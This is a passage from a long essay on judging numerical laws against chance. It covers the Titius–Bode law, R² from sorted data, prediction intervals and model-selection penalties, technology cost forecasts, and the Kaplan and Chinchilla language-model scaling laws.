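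When Hayes and Tremaine allowed all the traditional exceptions (one gap and three planets ignored), the solar system's misfit was 10 to 30 times smaller than the average for random systems. They discount this result because astronomers had chosen these types of exception to make the solar system fit. Their simulation corrects for the choice of which three planets to drop, because the same choice was available for every random system. It can't correct for the earlier decision to allow dropped planets and one gap rather than other exceptions. Another system might have fit better with two gaps, or with one planet counted twice.

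The traditional exceptions to the law also seem ordinary when compared with the random systems. The planets most often dropped from the fit were the innermost and outermost, which are less constrained because they have only one neighbour. Mercury and Pluto are in these positions. Adding a gap improved the fit in about 65% of cases, and the best place for it was equally likely to be between any two adjacent planets.

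Hayes and Tremaine checked whether the logarithmic scale had driven their result by repeating everything with planets spread evenly in the square root of distance, which roughly matches the expected density of the disc of gas and dust that planets form from. With no exceptions and no stability rule, the solar system's quantile fell only from about 0.20 to 0.15. A greater weakness is that their stability rules are probably too lenient. Simulations by other researchers suggest that systems of several planets need gaps of about 13 Hill radii to remain stable for a billion years, and the real outer planets are more than 15 Hill radii apart, but the strictest rule Hayes and Tremaine used required only eight. They expected that random systems surviving billions of years of simulated orbits would fit as well as ours, but they did not test this.

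The answer also depended on the restrictions in Lynch's simulation, and Lynch left the question open. Luboš Neslušan used the same method in 2004. Pletser (2017) reports in *Non-randomness of exponential distance relation in the planetary system* that Neslušan found chance would match the pattern 0.3% of the time when orbits could be anywhere and 3% of the time when they could not be close together. Changing only the null model therefore raised the probability of a chance match tenfold.

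### Why sorted numbers fall on a line

Many papers on planetary spacing report R², the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. The line relates the logarithm of a planet's distance or period to the planet's number, and R² is nearly always high. Cook found adjusted R² values between 0.94 and 0.99 for our solar system and eight others.

Sorting the numbers is enough to produce most of this close fit. If we draw nine random numbers between 0 and 1 and fit a line to them in the order drawn, R² will be 0.125 on average, because the order is unrelated to their values. If we first sort them from smallest to largest, the points have to rise from left to right, and a rising line will pass close to them.

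The appendix to Hayes and Tremaine gives the formula needed to calculate how close sorted random numbers come to a straight line. When n random numbers between 0 and 1 are in increasing order, the number in position i is on average i/(n + 1). With nine numbers the averages are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9, which lie on a straight line. Individual numbers stray from these positions, and the middle one typically misses 0.5 by about 0.15. But neighbouring numbers tend to stray in the same direction, so a fitted line can follow them. The sum of the nine numbers' squared distances from their mean is 0.667 on average, and the fitted line accounts for 0.62, or 93% of the total. The same calculation gives 90% for five numbers and 94% for ten.

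We would expect an R² of 0.93 from nine planets scattered at random on a logarithmic scale. The R² of a fit therefore has to be compared with the value that chance would produce, not with zero.

Data unrelated to astronomy can fit a straight line almost as well as the planets do. Pletser (2017), in *Lecar's Visual Comparison Method to Assess the Randomness of Bode's Law*, plotted four sets of ten numbers side by side: the planets' distances (on a log scale), the US population every ten years from 1850 to 1940, the logarithms of radioactive pollution at ten sites in northern England, and the sorted telephone numbers of ten town halls in Brussels. Their correlations with the numbers 1 to 10 were 0.997, 0.995, 0.985 and 0.982, respectively. The telephone numbers therefore have an R² (the squared correlation) of 0.96.

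The three-parameter formula is even more flexible. *Mendeléeff, Bode, and precognition* describes how its author and the statistician Jim Zidek fitted Bode's formula to various short sequences in 2003. It often fitted very well when the sequence was not erratic. It failed on the early prime numbers and on the gestation periods of ten mammals, from small to huge. The gestation periods fitted very well once the whale and the elephant were left out, just as defenders of the law left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto.

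### Lecar's eight plots and Pletser's reply

The astronomer Myron Lecar suggested in *Bode's Law* (1974) that random numbers could produce the nearly constant ratio between neighbouring planets' distances from the Sun, as long as neighbours were not too close together. The full paper, published in Nature a year earlier, used Stephen Dole's computer simulations of planets forming in a cloud of gas and dust. Lecar plotted seven of Dole's systems next to the real one and invited readers to pick out the real planets.

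In the discussion printed with the 1974 summary, Douglas Heggie pointed out that if the pattern in the logarithms were accidental, plotting plain distances should work equally well. Dermott, who had recently published a statistical study of the law, replied that nobody disputed that the orbits are non-random on a linear scale. Dermott thought the interesting claim was that they are non-random on a logarithmic scale, and that this claim was untrue.

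Pletser objected that Lecar, a sceptic of the law, had selected the evidence. Dole ran 200 simulations and published pictures of 20 systems. The seven Lecar used all had ten planets and were among the most regular of the 20. The objection is fair, because choosing the random systems that look most like the solar system is a post hoc choice, which is what sceptics criticise in the law's defenders.

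Pletser then generated 1,000 random systems of ten bodies with each of three random-number generators, discarding those with neighbours too close together. The real planets have a ratio of 1.71 and a correlation of 0.997. Of the random systems, only 3.4% to 5.4% had correlations above 0.995. Their average ratios were 1.34, 1.38 and 1.45, well below the real one. Pletser concluded that random numbers can't reproduce the planetary spacing.

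The result for the ratio is weak because Pletser drew the random distances evenly on a linear scale, not a logarithmic one. Ten distances drawn this way crowd together at the far end when measured as ratios, and their typical ratio is about 1.3 regardless of how the real planets are spaced. Pletser therefore tested a hypothesis that Dermott had already said nobody defended. Pletser's significance test also exaggerates the evidence. It tests whether the real ratio equals the middle of the random ratios and gives a score of 31 standard deviations, but that score would keep growing if Pletser ran more simulations. A direct count is simpler and gives a probability of 0.4%, since four of the 1,000 random systems had a ratio above the real one.

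The correlation result is more robust. Under Pletser's null model, a fit as close as the real planets' has a probability of a few percent. This is similar to the best quantiles Hayes and Tremaine found, and it is some evidence of regularity beyond what sorting produces.

### Comparisons with planets around other stars

Many systems together can show more than a single system can. Krommydas and Scardigli compared their 32 real systems with 4,000 random ones, 1,000 each with five, six, seven and eight planets. The average R² was 0.966 for the real systems and 0.905 for the random ones. They concluded that the rule was very unlikely to be due to chance.

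Krommydas and Scardigli, like Pletser, drew their random periods evenly on a linear scale, but that choice makes little difference here. For numbers that are random on a logarithmic scale, the calculation above gives about 0.90 for five planets and 0.92 for eight, compared with their 0.897 and 0.912. The real systems are therefore more regular on average than sorted random numbers. However, the random systems had no stability rule, so two planets could have nearly the same period.

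They acknowledge that systems built with Hayes and Tremaine's stability rules fit better than purely random ones, and about as well as some real systems. They see this as support for the law because it shows that the law describes a real property of planetary systems. Hayes and Tremaine largely agree about the planets but have a different standard for confirming a law, and they conclude from the same result that the law's only significance is that stable systems tend to be regular.

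The R² of a real system also depends on whether the analyst adds planets. Krommydas and Scardigli inserted one hypothetical planet into each of the seven systems with an R² below 0.95, and the best insertion raised R² above 0.95 in all seven. In Kepler-186, adding a planet at the widest jump raised R² from 0.927 to 0.988, while adding one between the first two planets lowered it to 0.864. They report the added planets as predictions and don't use them in the average, so these planets don't count as evidence for the rule.

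Lara and colleagues ran a stronger test on 27 systems with at least five planets. They fitted an exponential to the first four planets discovered in each, or to the four with the shortest periods if all were announced together. If R² was below 0.992, they added empty places until it reached that value. They then checked the result against the remaining planets. A system counted as a success if the same empty places remained when they added those planets to the fit, and the predicted periods were within 32% of the real ones.

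The method succeeded in 21 of the 27 systems (78%). The paper also applied the same method to 900 random systems with periods between 1 and 100 days. It succeeded only 26% of the time when the periods came from an exponentially increasing distribution, which the paper considers most like real systems.

The 32% tolerance rules out very little. It came from the solar system, where the same method, applied to the planets that Titius knew, missed Uranus by that much. A prediction passes if it is between 0.68 and 1.32 times the real period, a range that spans a factor of 1.94. In 18 of the 21 successful systems, the predicted places are closer together than that, so a planet with any period would have been within 32% of one of them. In HD 34445, for example, the outermost planet matched the fourth place beyond the planets used in the fit. Across the 21 systems, a planet placed at random would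 be about 14% from the nearest predicted place on average, so the 9.8% average error that Lara and colleagues report is only a little better than chance.

The difference between 78% and 26% must therefore come mainly from the other condition, that the empty places remain the same as planets are added. Real systems meet this condition more often than random ones, which is good evidence that their planets are more evenly spaced than independent random draws. It is weaker evidence that the formula can predict where the next planet is. The random systems again had no minimum spacing, so the test can't distinguish a law of spacing from the fact that planets don't orbit very close together.

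### Physical reasons for regular spacing

Stability is one of several physical explanations for the spacing, and most of them lead to a roughly constant ratio between neighbouring orbits. François Graner and Bérengère Dubrulle argued in 1994 that the disc from which the planets formed had no preferred length, a property called scale invariance. If nothing in the disc distinguishes 1 AU from 10 AU, any regular pattern in it has to be a geometric progression, with each distance a fixed multiple of the one before. This explains why the spacing is exponential but doesn't determine the ratio.

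Other explanations rely on resonances. Stuart Weidenschilling and Donald Davis argued in 1985 that drag from the gas in the disc traps small solid bodies in resonances just outside a growing planet. The trapped bodies' orbits become more elongated until they cross and the bodies collide, so a second planet is unlikely to form inside the 2:3 resonance. Hayes and Tremaine based one of their rules on this argument.

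Markus Aschwanden proposed in 2018 that neighbouring planets settle into orbital periods in simple whole-number ratios. He matched the nine neighbouring pairs in the solar system, counting Ceres and Pluto, to five ratios: 3:2, 5:3, 2:1, 5:2 and 3:1. Krommydas and Scardigli report that the distances calculated from these ratios average 1.00 ± 0.04 times the real ones, against 0.95 ± 0.13 for the Titius–Bode law. But Aschwanden's method chooses a ratio separately for each of the nine pairs, from all the ratios of whole numbers up to 5. That makes a close fit much easier to get than with the Titius–Bode law, which has two free parameters for the whole system.

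A derivation from Newton's laws would be more convincing than a fit. Bass and Del Popolo, in *Dynamical Derivation of Bode's Law*, claim to have one. They consider each planet together with only the Sun and the next planet out, and conclude that the pair is stable only if the outer orbit is

1 / √((3/2)^(2/3) − 1) = 1.795

times as wide as the inner one. They compare this with the ratios from the asteroids out to Uranus, which are between 1.84 and 2.00. It does not match the ratios for Venus and the Earth (1.38), the Earth and Mars (1.52) or Uranus and Neptune (1.57), all of which have been stable for billions of years. It also gives a constant ratio, with no place for the 0.4 in Titius's formula. Hayes and Tremaine reviewed the physical explanations available in the 1990s and found none of them entirely convincing.

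If regular spacing arises because unstable planets disappear slowly, older systems should be more regular. Krommydas and Scardigli compared R² with stellar age, for stars from about 0.5 to 9 billion years old, and found no relationship. This counts against unstable planets disappearing over billions of years, although it is compatible with a process that finishes early. With about 30 systems, and some ages uncertain by several billion years, they could easily have missed a weak trend.

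None of this supports the numbers in Titius's formula. In the fits by Lara and colleagues, the ratio between the periods of successive places ranges from 1.3 to 4.4 across systems, which corresponds to distance ratios between about 1.2 and 2.7. An extra constant like Titius's 0.4 is a common by-product of fitting three free parameters to a few planets. When Hayes and Tremaine fitted the formula to random systems, the constant was often above zero, with values spread evenly up to about 0.5 AU, even when nothing in the simulation favoured one distance over another.

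*A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology*, which Good wrote long after the exchange with Efron, lists the Titius–Bode law among hypotheses that are probably wrong but may be "suggestive of something better". Good compares it with William Prout's proposal of 1815 that every atomic weight is a multiple of hydrogen's. In a table of 49 atomic weights from 1960, 27 are within 0.1 of a whole number, where chance would give about 10. Prout's hypothesis is false, but the excess arises because atomic nuclei consist of protons and neutrons, which have nearly equal masses. Similarly, orbital stability may have caused a rough regularity in the planets' spacing, which Titius described with too much precision.

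## How parameters, data points and distance ahead limit a forecast

Titius had six planetary distances and a formula with three free parameters. Someone who fits a line to a few yearly measurements also has little data, but can calculate the forecast's likely error. That calculation assumes the trend is linear, so it leaves out any error from choosing the wrong type of curve.

### The error of an extended line

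Suppose the true trend is a straight line and each measurement misses it by a random amount, which statisticians call noise. The fitted line has two free parameters, its height and its slope. The textbook chapter *Prediction Intervals* splits the error of a forecast into two parts. The fitted line is not exactly the true one, and the new measurement will have noise of its own. Together they give a standard error, the typical size of the miss. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* has the formula:

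standard error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / Sxx)

Here s is the typical size of the noise, estimated from the scatter of the points around the fitted line. The number of points is n, the date of the forecast is t₀, the average date in the data is t̄, and Sxx is the sum of the squared differences between each date and t̄. Under the root, the 1 accounts for noise in the new measurement and 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height. The last term accounts for uncertainty about the line's slope and is the only one that grows as t₀ moves further from t̄.

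For a straight line fitted to eight yearly measurements, in years 1 to 8, the average date is 4.5 and Sxx, the sum of squared deviations from that average, is 42. Year 11 is three years past the last measurement and 6.5 years from the average date, so the standard error of its forecast is s × √(1 + 0.125 + 6.5²/42), or 1.46 s, where s is the residual standard deviation. For year 18, ten years past the last measurement, it is 2.34 s.

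To get a 95% range, the analyst multiplies the standard error by a multiplier that depends on the number of data points minus the number of free parameters. For a line, the multiplier is 1.96 with very many points, 2.45 with eight, 4.3 with four and 12.7 with three. With two points, the line passes through both, leaving no scatter from which to estimate s. *Prediction interval (PI) for Y given x* gives the same rule for curves with any number of parameters. The curve through Venus, Earth and Mars had three parameters and three planets, so the fit gave no information about how large its errors would be farther out.

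### The cost of one more parameter

A quadratic curve adds a third parameter, the curvature, which lets the trend bend. The table gives the standard error, in units of s, for the eight yearly points and for two ways of collecting sixteen points.

| Data | Line, 3 years ahead | Quadratic, 3 years ahead | Line, 10 years ahead | Quadratic, 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 yearly points | 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 13.9 |
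| 16 half-yearly points over the same 8 years | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| 16 yearly points | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.0 |

With eight yearly points, adding a third parameter, the curvature, doubles the forecast error three years ahead and makes it six times as large ten years ahead. The points determine the slope to within about 0.15 s per year and the curvature to within about 0.08 s per year squared. The effect of a slope error grows in proportion to the distance from the middle of the data, while the effect of a curvature error grows roughly with the square of that distance. At year 18, the slope error is multiplied by 13.5, giving 2.1 s, and the curvature error by 177 (13.5², less a correction of 5.25), giving 13.7 s. Within the data, the third parameter adds little error. For a repeat measurement in year 8, the standard error is 1.2 s with the line and 1.3 s with the quadratic.

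On a logarithmic chart, these differences correspond to ratios in the measured quantity. If the measurements scatter by about 10% around an exponential trend, one standard error ten years ahead is a factor of 1.26 for the straight line and 4 for the bending one. The table also shows that a longer record reduces the error more than a denser one.

The line can also forecast badly, because its average miss is 2.3 s only if the true trend is straight. Suppose the trend has a curvature of 0.08 s per year squared. Over the eight years this would bend it by about 0.9 s, which is less than the noise in a single measurement and too little to see on a chart. Ten years ahead, the line would then miss by 13.9 s on average, the same as the quadratic. With any smaller curvature, the line would forecast better than the quadratic, even though the true trend is quadratic. Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?*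 (2010) criticises the common assumption that a model that explains well must also predict well, and this is a simple case where that assumption fails.

The choice between a line and a gentle curve can matter more than everything in the error formula, and eight data points are often too few to show which is right.

### Penalties for flexible models

Statisticians have several rules for deciding whether an extra parameter is worth having. The two best known are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

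AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

L is the probability of the data under the fitted curve, k is the number of free parameters (including the size of the noise), and n is the number of data points. The model with the lower score is preferred. Even a useless parameter raises ln L by about a half on average, because it lets the curve follow some of the noise. On new data the same parameter lowers ln L by about a half. The value of ln L on the fitted data is therefore too high by about 1 per parameter, and Akaike's 2k corrects for this. In BIC the penalty per parameter is ln n, which is 2.08 for eight points, hardly more than Akaike's 2, and 6.9 for a thousand.

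With eight points, a quadratic gets a better AIC score than a line if it reduces the sum of squared errors by at least 22%. For BIC, the threshold is 23%. If the true trend is straight, chance alone produces reductions that large 29% and 28% of the time, so selecting a curve by either score would add a bend that isn't there in more than a quarter of cases. A version of AIC corrected for small samples adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to the score, where n is the number of points and k is the number of fitted parameters, including the noise variance. This raises the threshold to 69%, which chance reaches only 2% of the time. The corrected version is much better here, but it will also miss most real bends.

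AIC is also limited for forecasting because Akaike's correction assumes that new measurements come from the same range as the old ones. The quadratic's extra parameter adds an average of s²/8 to the squared error of a prediction within the eight years of data, but 186 s² ten years ahead, about 1,500 times as much. A model with a good AIC score can therefore be a poor choice for extrapolation.

Bayesian statistics penalises flexible models without a separate rule. It scores a model by the average probability it gives the data over all the parameter values that seemed possible beforehand, rather than by the probability at the best-fitting values. Suppose a forecaster thought the curvature could be anywhere between −s and +s per year squared. The eight points fit well only in a small part of that range, and the rest lowers the average. The quadratic's score is then about ten times lower than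 the probability at its best fit, so that best fit has to make the data at least ten times more probable than the line does before the Bayes factor favours the quadratic. If the forecaster had allowed a range ten times wider, the penalty would be a factor of about 100. BIC approximates this calculation for large samples and leaves out the prior range. With few data points, the result depends heavily on that range, which is an assumption, as Good's and Efron's null models were.

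### One parameter that fits everything

AIC and BIC both count parameters, and a count can mislead. Enrico Fermi credited the mathematician John von Neumann with the remark, which the blogger telescoper (2021) recalls, that four parameters were enough to fit an elephant and a fifth would make it wiggle its trunk. In 2018 Steven Piantadosi of the University of Rochester needed only one. Mother Jones' *How to Draw an Elephant Using Trigonometry* (2018) shows the result, a scatterplot of an elephant drawn by a single equation with one adjustable number. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, used a similar formula to produce animal shapes, small colour images and a recording of a voice saying "Hello world":

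f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) × arcsin √α)

Here x is the position of a data point in the list (0, 1, 2 and so on), and τ is a constant that sets the accuracy. Only α changes from one data set to another.

The trick is easiest to see in decimal. Suppose the data are 0.31, 0.47 and 0.92. Written one after another, they form the single number 0.314792, which is within 0.01 of the first data point. Multiplying it by 100 and dropping the whole part leaves 0.4792, which is within 0.01 of the second. Repeating the step gives 0.92. The parameter contains the entire data set, and the formula only extracts it. Boué does the same in binary, where each doubling moves the digits one place to the left, and uses the sine function to turn the jumps into a smooth curve.

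Boué stored the first 95 daily values of a series of S&P 500 share prices in a single parameter, α, with about 230 decimal digits. The formula reproduces all 95 closely, but from the next day on it gives random numbers within the range of the earlier prices.

The amount of information in the parameters is a better measure of flexibility. The 95 prices, at 8 binary digits each, take 760 binary digits, and α needs just as many, so the formula saves nothing. Titius's three numbers have four digits in total and give eight distances, from Mercury to Uranus, to within about 5%. That is some compression, though specifying one of the 260 fits that the traditional exceptions allow takes another two or three digits. Boué recommends measures of this type, including minimum description length, which selects the model with the smallest total length for the model and its errors. *A Tutorial on Fisher Information*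 (2017) explains how to calculate a model's complexity on that basis. This complexity depends on the functional form as well as the number of parameters.

Few forecasters use formulas like Boué's, and for ordinary lines and curves the number of parameters is a reasonable guide to flexibility. A more common problem is that forecasters make choices they don't count as parameters.

### Forking paths

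In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish "fishing", which means running many tests and reporting the best, from running one test chosen after seeing the data. They doubt that fishing is common. Researchers accused of it truthfully reply that they ran one test, but this does not answer the objection that the data guided their choice of test.

One of their examples resembles the treatment of Neptune and Pluto. Petersen and colleagues reported in 2013 that upper-body strength affected men's views on redistributing wealth, and that the effect depended on social class. They measured strength by arm circumference, and two of their three samples were students. With the questionnaire from the Danish sample, the effect in the American sample was not significant. It became significant after they removed two questions that agreed poorly with the others in the American data.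 Removing unreliable questions is good practice, but they used the same data to choose which ones to remove, and a p-value calculated afterwards doesn't account for that choice.

Someone fitting a trend also has to choose which year to start from, whether to use a logarithmic scale, whether to drop an odd point, whether to include every product or only the best one of each year, and whether to allow a breakpoint, where the trend line can change slope. With two options for each, these five choices give 32 possible analyses. If the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would show a "significant" pattern in pure noise at the 5% level would be 81%. Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. AIC and BIC do not penalize these choices, because k counts only the fitted parameters.

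### When errors accumulate

The formula for a fitted line treats each year's noise as a passing accident. A bad year has no effect on the next one. For prices and technologies this is often wrong, because next year's price starts from this year's. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore use a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, μ is the average change per year, and n(t) is that year's random shock, of typical size K. Each shock carries over into all later values. The forecast starts from the latest value and continues the average yearly change from the last m years. That average is the last value minus the first, divided by m, so only two data points determine the slope.

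The error τ years ahead has two sources:

- The τ future shocks each have variance K², so together they contribute τK².
- The average of m past changes has variance K²/m. Extending it over τ years multiplies its error by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² and contributes τ²K²/m.

The error variance is K²(τ + τ²/m), where the first term comes from future shocks and the second from uncertainty about the slope. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, and the slope term is larger when the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back. With five past changes and a forecast of twenty years, the shocks contribute 20K² and the slope 80K². K also has to be estimated from the same few data, which raises the expected squared error relative to the estimated K by a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 for five past changes and infinite for three.

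Suppose the shocks in the eight yearly points accumulate, but the analyst fits a straight line and uses the formula for passing noise. Ten years ahead, the formula would typically give a standard error of about 1.9 K, whereas the true figure would be about 5.2 K, so the stated range would be too narrow by a factor of 2.7. The mistake is hard to detect from the data. Farmer and Lafond had records of 8 to 79 years, and found most of them much too short for the usual tests of whether shocks persist.

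Farmer and Lafond tested their formula with hindcasts, which fit a curve to early data only and score it on the later data. Using cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, beer and DNA sequencing, they made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all, each based on five past changes. The errors grew with distance roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. To explain the difference, they let shocks in neighbouring years be related, with a strength θ. A value of 0.63 matches the errors well, but estimating θ from the individual cost records gave about 0.25, which their tests rejected. Because they chose 0.63 to match the errors, the good match is weaker evidence than the growth with distance, which they did not adjust. The errors may be larger for another reason, such as trends that change slope.

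They also began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose improvement over the full record was not statistically significant, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which trends would last, so removing the 13 probably made the hindcasts somewhat more accurate than real forecasts would have been. Dropping half of the remaining technologies at random made little difference, but that does not test the effect of removing those 13.

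Forecast errors fell steadily as the record grew from 4 to 16 past changes, so the older data were still worth using. Technologies that improve faster are also less predictable, with K rising by about 0.76 for each unit of yearly improvement in the logarithm of cost. Transistors improved by 0.50 a year with a K of 0.24, and DNA sequencing by 0.84 with a K of 0.83.

The forecast range for solar panel prices is wide. The forecast uses 33 past changes, over which the price fell by about 10% a year, and starts from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. The method's central forecast for 2030 is about $0.15 per watt, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.13 and about a 5% chance of a price above the 2013 level.

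### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Hindcasts can also compare functional forms. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they picked a past date, fitted each formula to the data before it, and scored the forecasts for every later year.

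| Formula | Cost depends on | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | all units produced so far | best overall |
| Wright's law, one year's delay | all units produced up to the year before | close to Wright's |
| Moore's law | time | slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard's law | units produced this year | worst at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | this year's units and all units so far | worse at long range |
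| Nordhaus | time and all units so far | good in-sample, dropped for large errors out-of-sample |

The two formulas with an extra variable, and so an extra parameter, forecast badly. Nagy and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in both cases. Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well but then produced large, erratic forecast errors, the same pattern as the quadratic in the worked example.

Among the remaining formulas, the differences in error between technologies were about ten times as large as those between formulas. For every formula, the square root of the error in the logarithm of cost grew by about 0.025 a year. The forecast for household solar electricity, made with data up to 2009, was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

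Wright's law and Moore's law perform almost equally well because production in the database mostly grew at a steady rate. Under Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time, as e^(−at). If total production also grows exponentially, as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to production raised to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. Both laws then fit, and no hindcast can separate them. They give different forecasts only when production growth speeds up or slows down, and the database had too few such cases to show which law is better. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

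A forecast based on Wright's law requires a forecast of production, unlike one based on Moore's law. *From Sputnik to Starship* applies Wright's law to rocket launches and forecasts that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. This assumes that the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year, its average from 2010 to 2025, so the forecast extrapolates both that growth and the relation between mass launched and cost.

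### Two orders of magnitude

Wright's law is a power law, so it is a straight line on two logarithmic axes, but over a short range many other curves look just as straight. In a 2012 article in Science, Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter proposed a rule of thumb that a power law should look roughly straight over at least two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100, on both axes.

To see why, suppose the true relationship is y = ln x, not a power law, and an analyst has data for x between 100 and 1,000. A power law fitted through the two endpoints has an exponent of 0.176 and differs from the true values by at most about 2% in between, which an ordinary data set would not reveal. At x = 1,000,000, the power law gives 23.3, while the true value is 13.8. The data covered a factor of ten in x but only a factor of 1.5 in y, far short of the standard. The data for Kepler's third law meet it easily, since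 the nine bodies from Mercury to Pluto cover a factor of 100 in distance and 1,000 in period.

Stumpf and Porter also asked for a mechanism that would produce the power law. They gave their highest rating to the relation between body size and metabolic rate, which has a theory behind it and holds from bacteria to whales. They complained that most reported power laws fail statistical tests. The Overcoming Bias post *Rah Power Laws* objected that they had misread the tests they relied on. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), the source of those tests, examined 24 data sets and firmly rejected a power law in only seven. The post is right about the count, but failing to reject a power law doesn't show that it fits better than the alternatives, and in most of the 24 cases some other curve did about as well. The factor of 100 is a rule of thumb, useful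 mainly for identifying when data cover too narrow a range to show much of a bend in a straight line.

### Prediction against accommodation

In philosophy of science, accommodation means building a theory to fit known data. Philosophers disagree about whether such data support a theory less than data it predicted. Ronald Giere held that only predicted data can support a theory. John Maynard Keynes and Colin Howson saw no difference, since the logical relation between a theory and a fact doesn't depend on when anyone learned the fact. Many others think prediction usually counts for more.

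Scientists behave as if predicting a result counts for more than explaining it afterwards. *State of the field*, a review of the dispute, discusses a scientist who falsely claims to have predicted a result she had already seen. The lie would be harmless if prediction added nothing, but the review quotes Michael Gardner's view that it would be like fabricating experimental results.

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), attribute the difference between predicting data and accommodating it (fitting a curve to data already in hand) to overfitting. Suppose two forecasters' curves match the same ten data points equally well, but one forecaster fitted all ten points while the other fitted five and predicted the rest. A curve that followed the noise in the first five points would be unlikely to predict the other five well. The second forecaster's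 success is therefore evidence that the curve balances simplicity against fit, and such a curve should do better on future data. On this account, accommodation is defective only when the forecaster's method does not guard against overfitting, so it is sound to fit all ten points with a suitable penalty for extra parameters.

Critics have attacked the step from a balanced curve to accurate forecasts. A balanced curve can still be wrong, as the line in the worked example is when the trend bends slightly. The account also implies that prediction matters only as a clue to the forecaster's method, so it would add nothing if we knew exactly how both curves were made.

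That last point is in effect a concession to Keynes and Howson, and it is convincing for simple cases. But readers of a forecast seldom know exactly how it was made. They can count the parameters in the formula, but not the starting years, exclusions and functional forms that the forecaster considered and dropped. No one can tailor those choices to data that do not exist yet, so a successful prediction cannot be the result of such tailoring, even if nobody recorded the choices. Uranus therefore supports Titius's formula more than Saturn does, although the formula fits both planets to within 5%.

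A prediction offers this protection only if readers also hear about the predictions that failed. If twenty forecasters each have a 10% chance of being right by luck, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%, so a reader who hears only about the successful forecast learns almost nothing. Hindcasts offer part of the protection, because the later data weren't used to fit the parameters, but the person who chose the method may have seen them. The protection is stronger when the method was chosen before the data were available. Theodore Wright published his law in 1936, before nearly all the data that Nagy and colleagues used to test it, while Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 after seeing the errors it was meant to explain.

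## Scaling laws measured in controlled training runs

Researchers can add a point to a scaling law by training another model, choosing its size and the amount of training text while holding the rest of the method fixed. Scaling laws have been tested more than any other curve in AI forecasting, though researchers have still made serious mistakes in fitting them.

### The five-parameter formula

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or 14%.

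Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published the most widely used scaling law in 2022. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model the team trained on its advice:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, the numbers in the network that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. (AI researchers usually call the weights parameters, but the free parameters of the formula are E, A, B, α and β.) E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited size and data because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

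Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The Chinchilla model has 70 billion weights and trained on 20 tokens per weight, or 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula then gives

L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

so 92% of the loss is the floor that no amount of training removes. Doubling both the weights and the tokens shrinks each of the other two terms by a little over a fifth, which lowers the total loss by only 1.7%. It also takes four times as much computing power, since training needs about C = 6ND arithmetic operations.

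For a fixed C, a bigger model has to make do with fewer tokens. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the best compromise is where α times the size term equals β times the data term. This gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α + β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent is 0.5, and size and data should grow at the same rate.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Two years before Chinchilla, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues had given different advice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Their formula has four free parameters and no floor:

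L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

Kaplan's team trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights and concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the computing power used for training. Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights and got an exponent of about 0.5. Given 100 times the computing power, Kaplan's result implies using 29 times the weights and 3.5 times the data, while Hoffmann's implies using about ten times as much of each. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that, by Hoffmann's analysis, GPT-3 and other large models of the time were trained on too little data for their size.

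In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced much of the gap to how the two teams counted weights. Kaplan's team left out the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers and contains most of the weights in small models. Among two-layer networks with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and lists of 64 to 2,048 numbers, the largest has about 1,000 times as many weights as the smallest if the table is left out, but only about 60 times as many if it is counted. Leaving out the table therefore makes model size seem to grow much faster with computing power.

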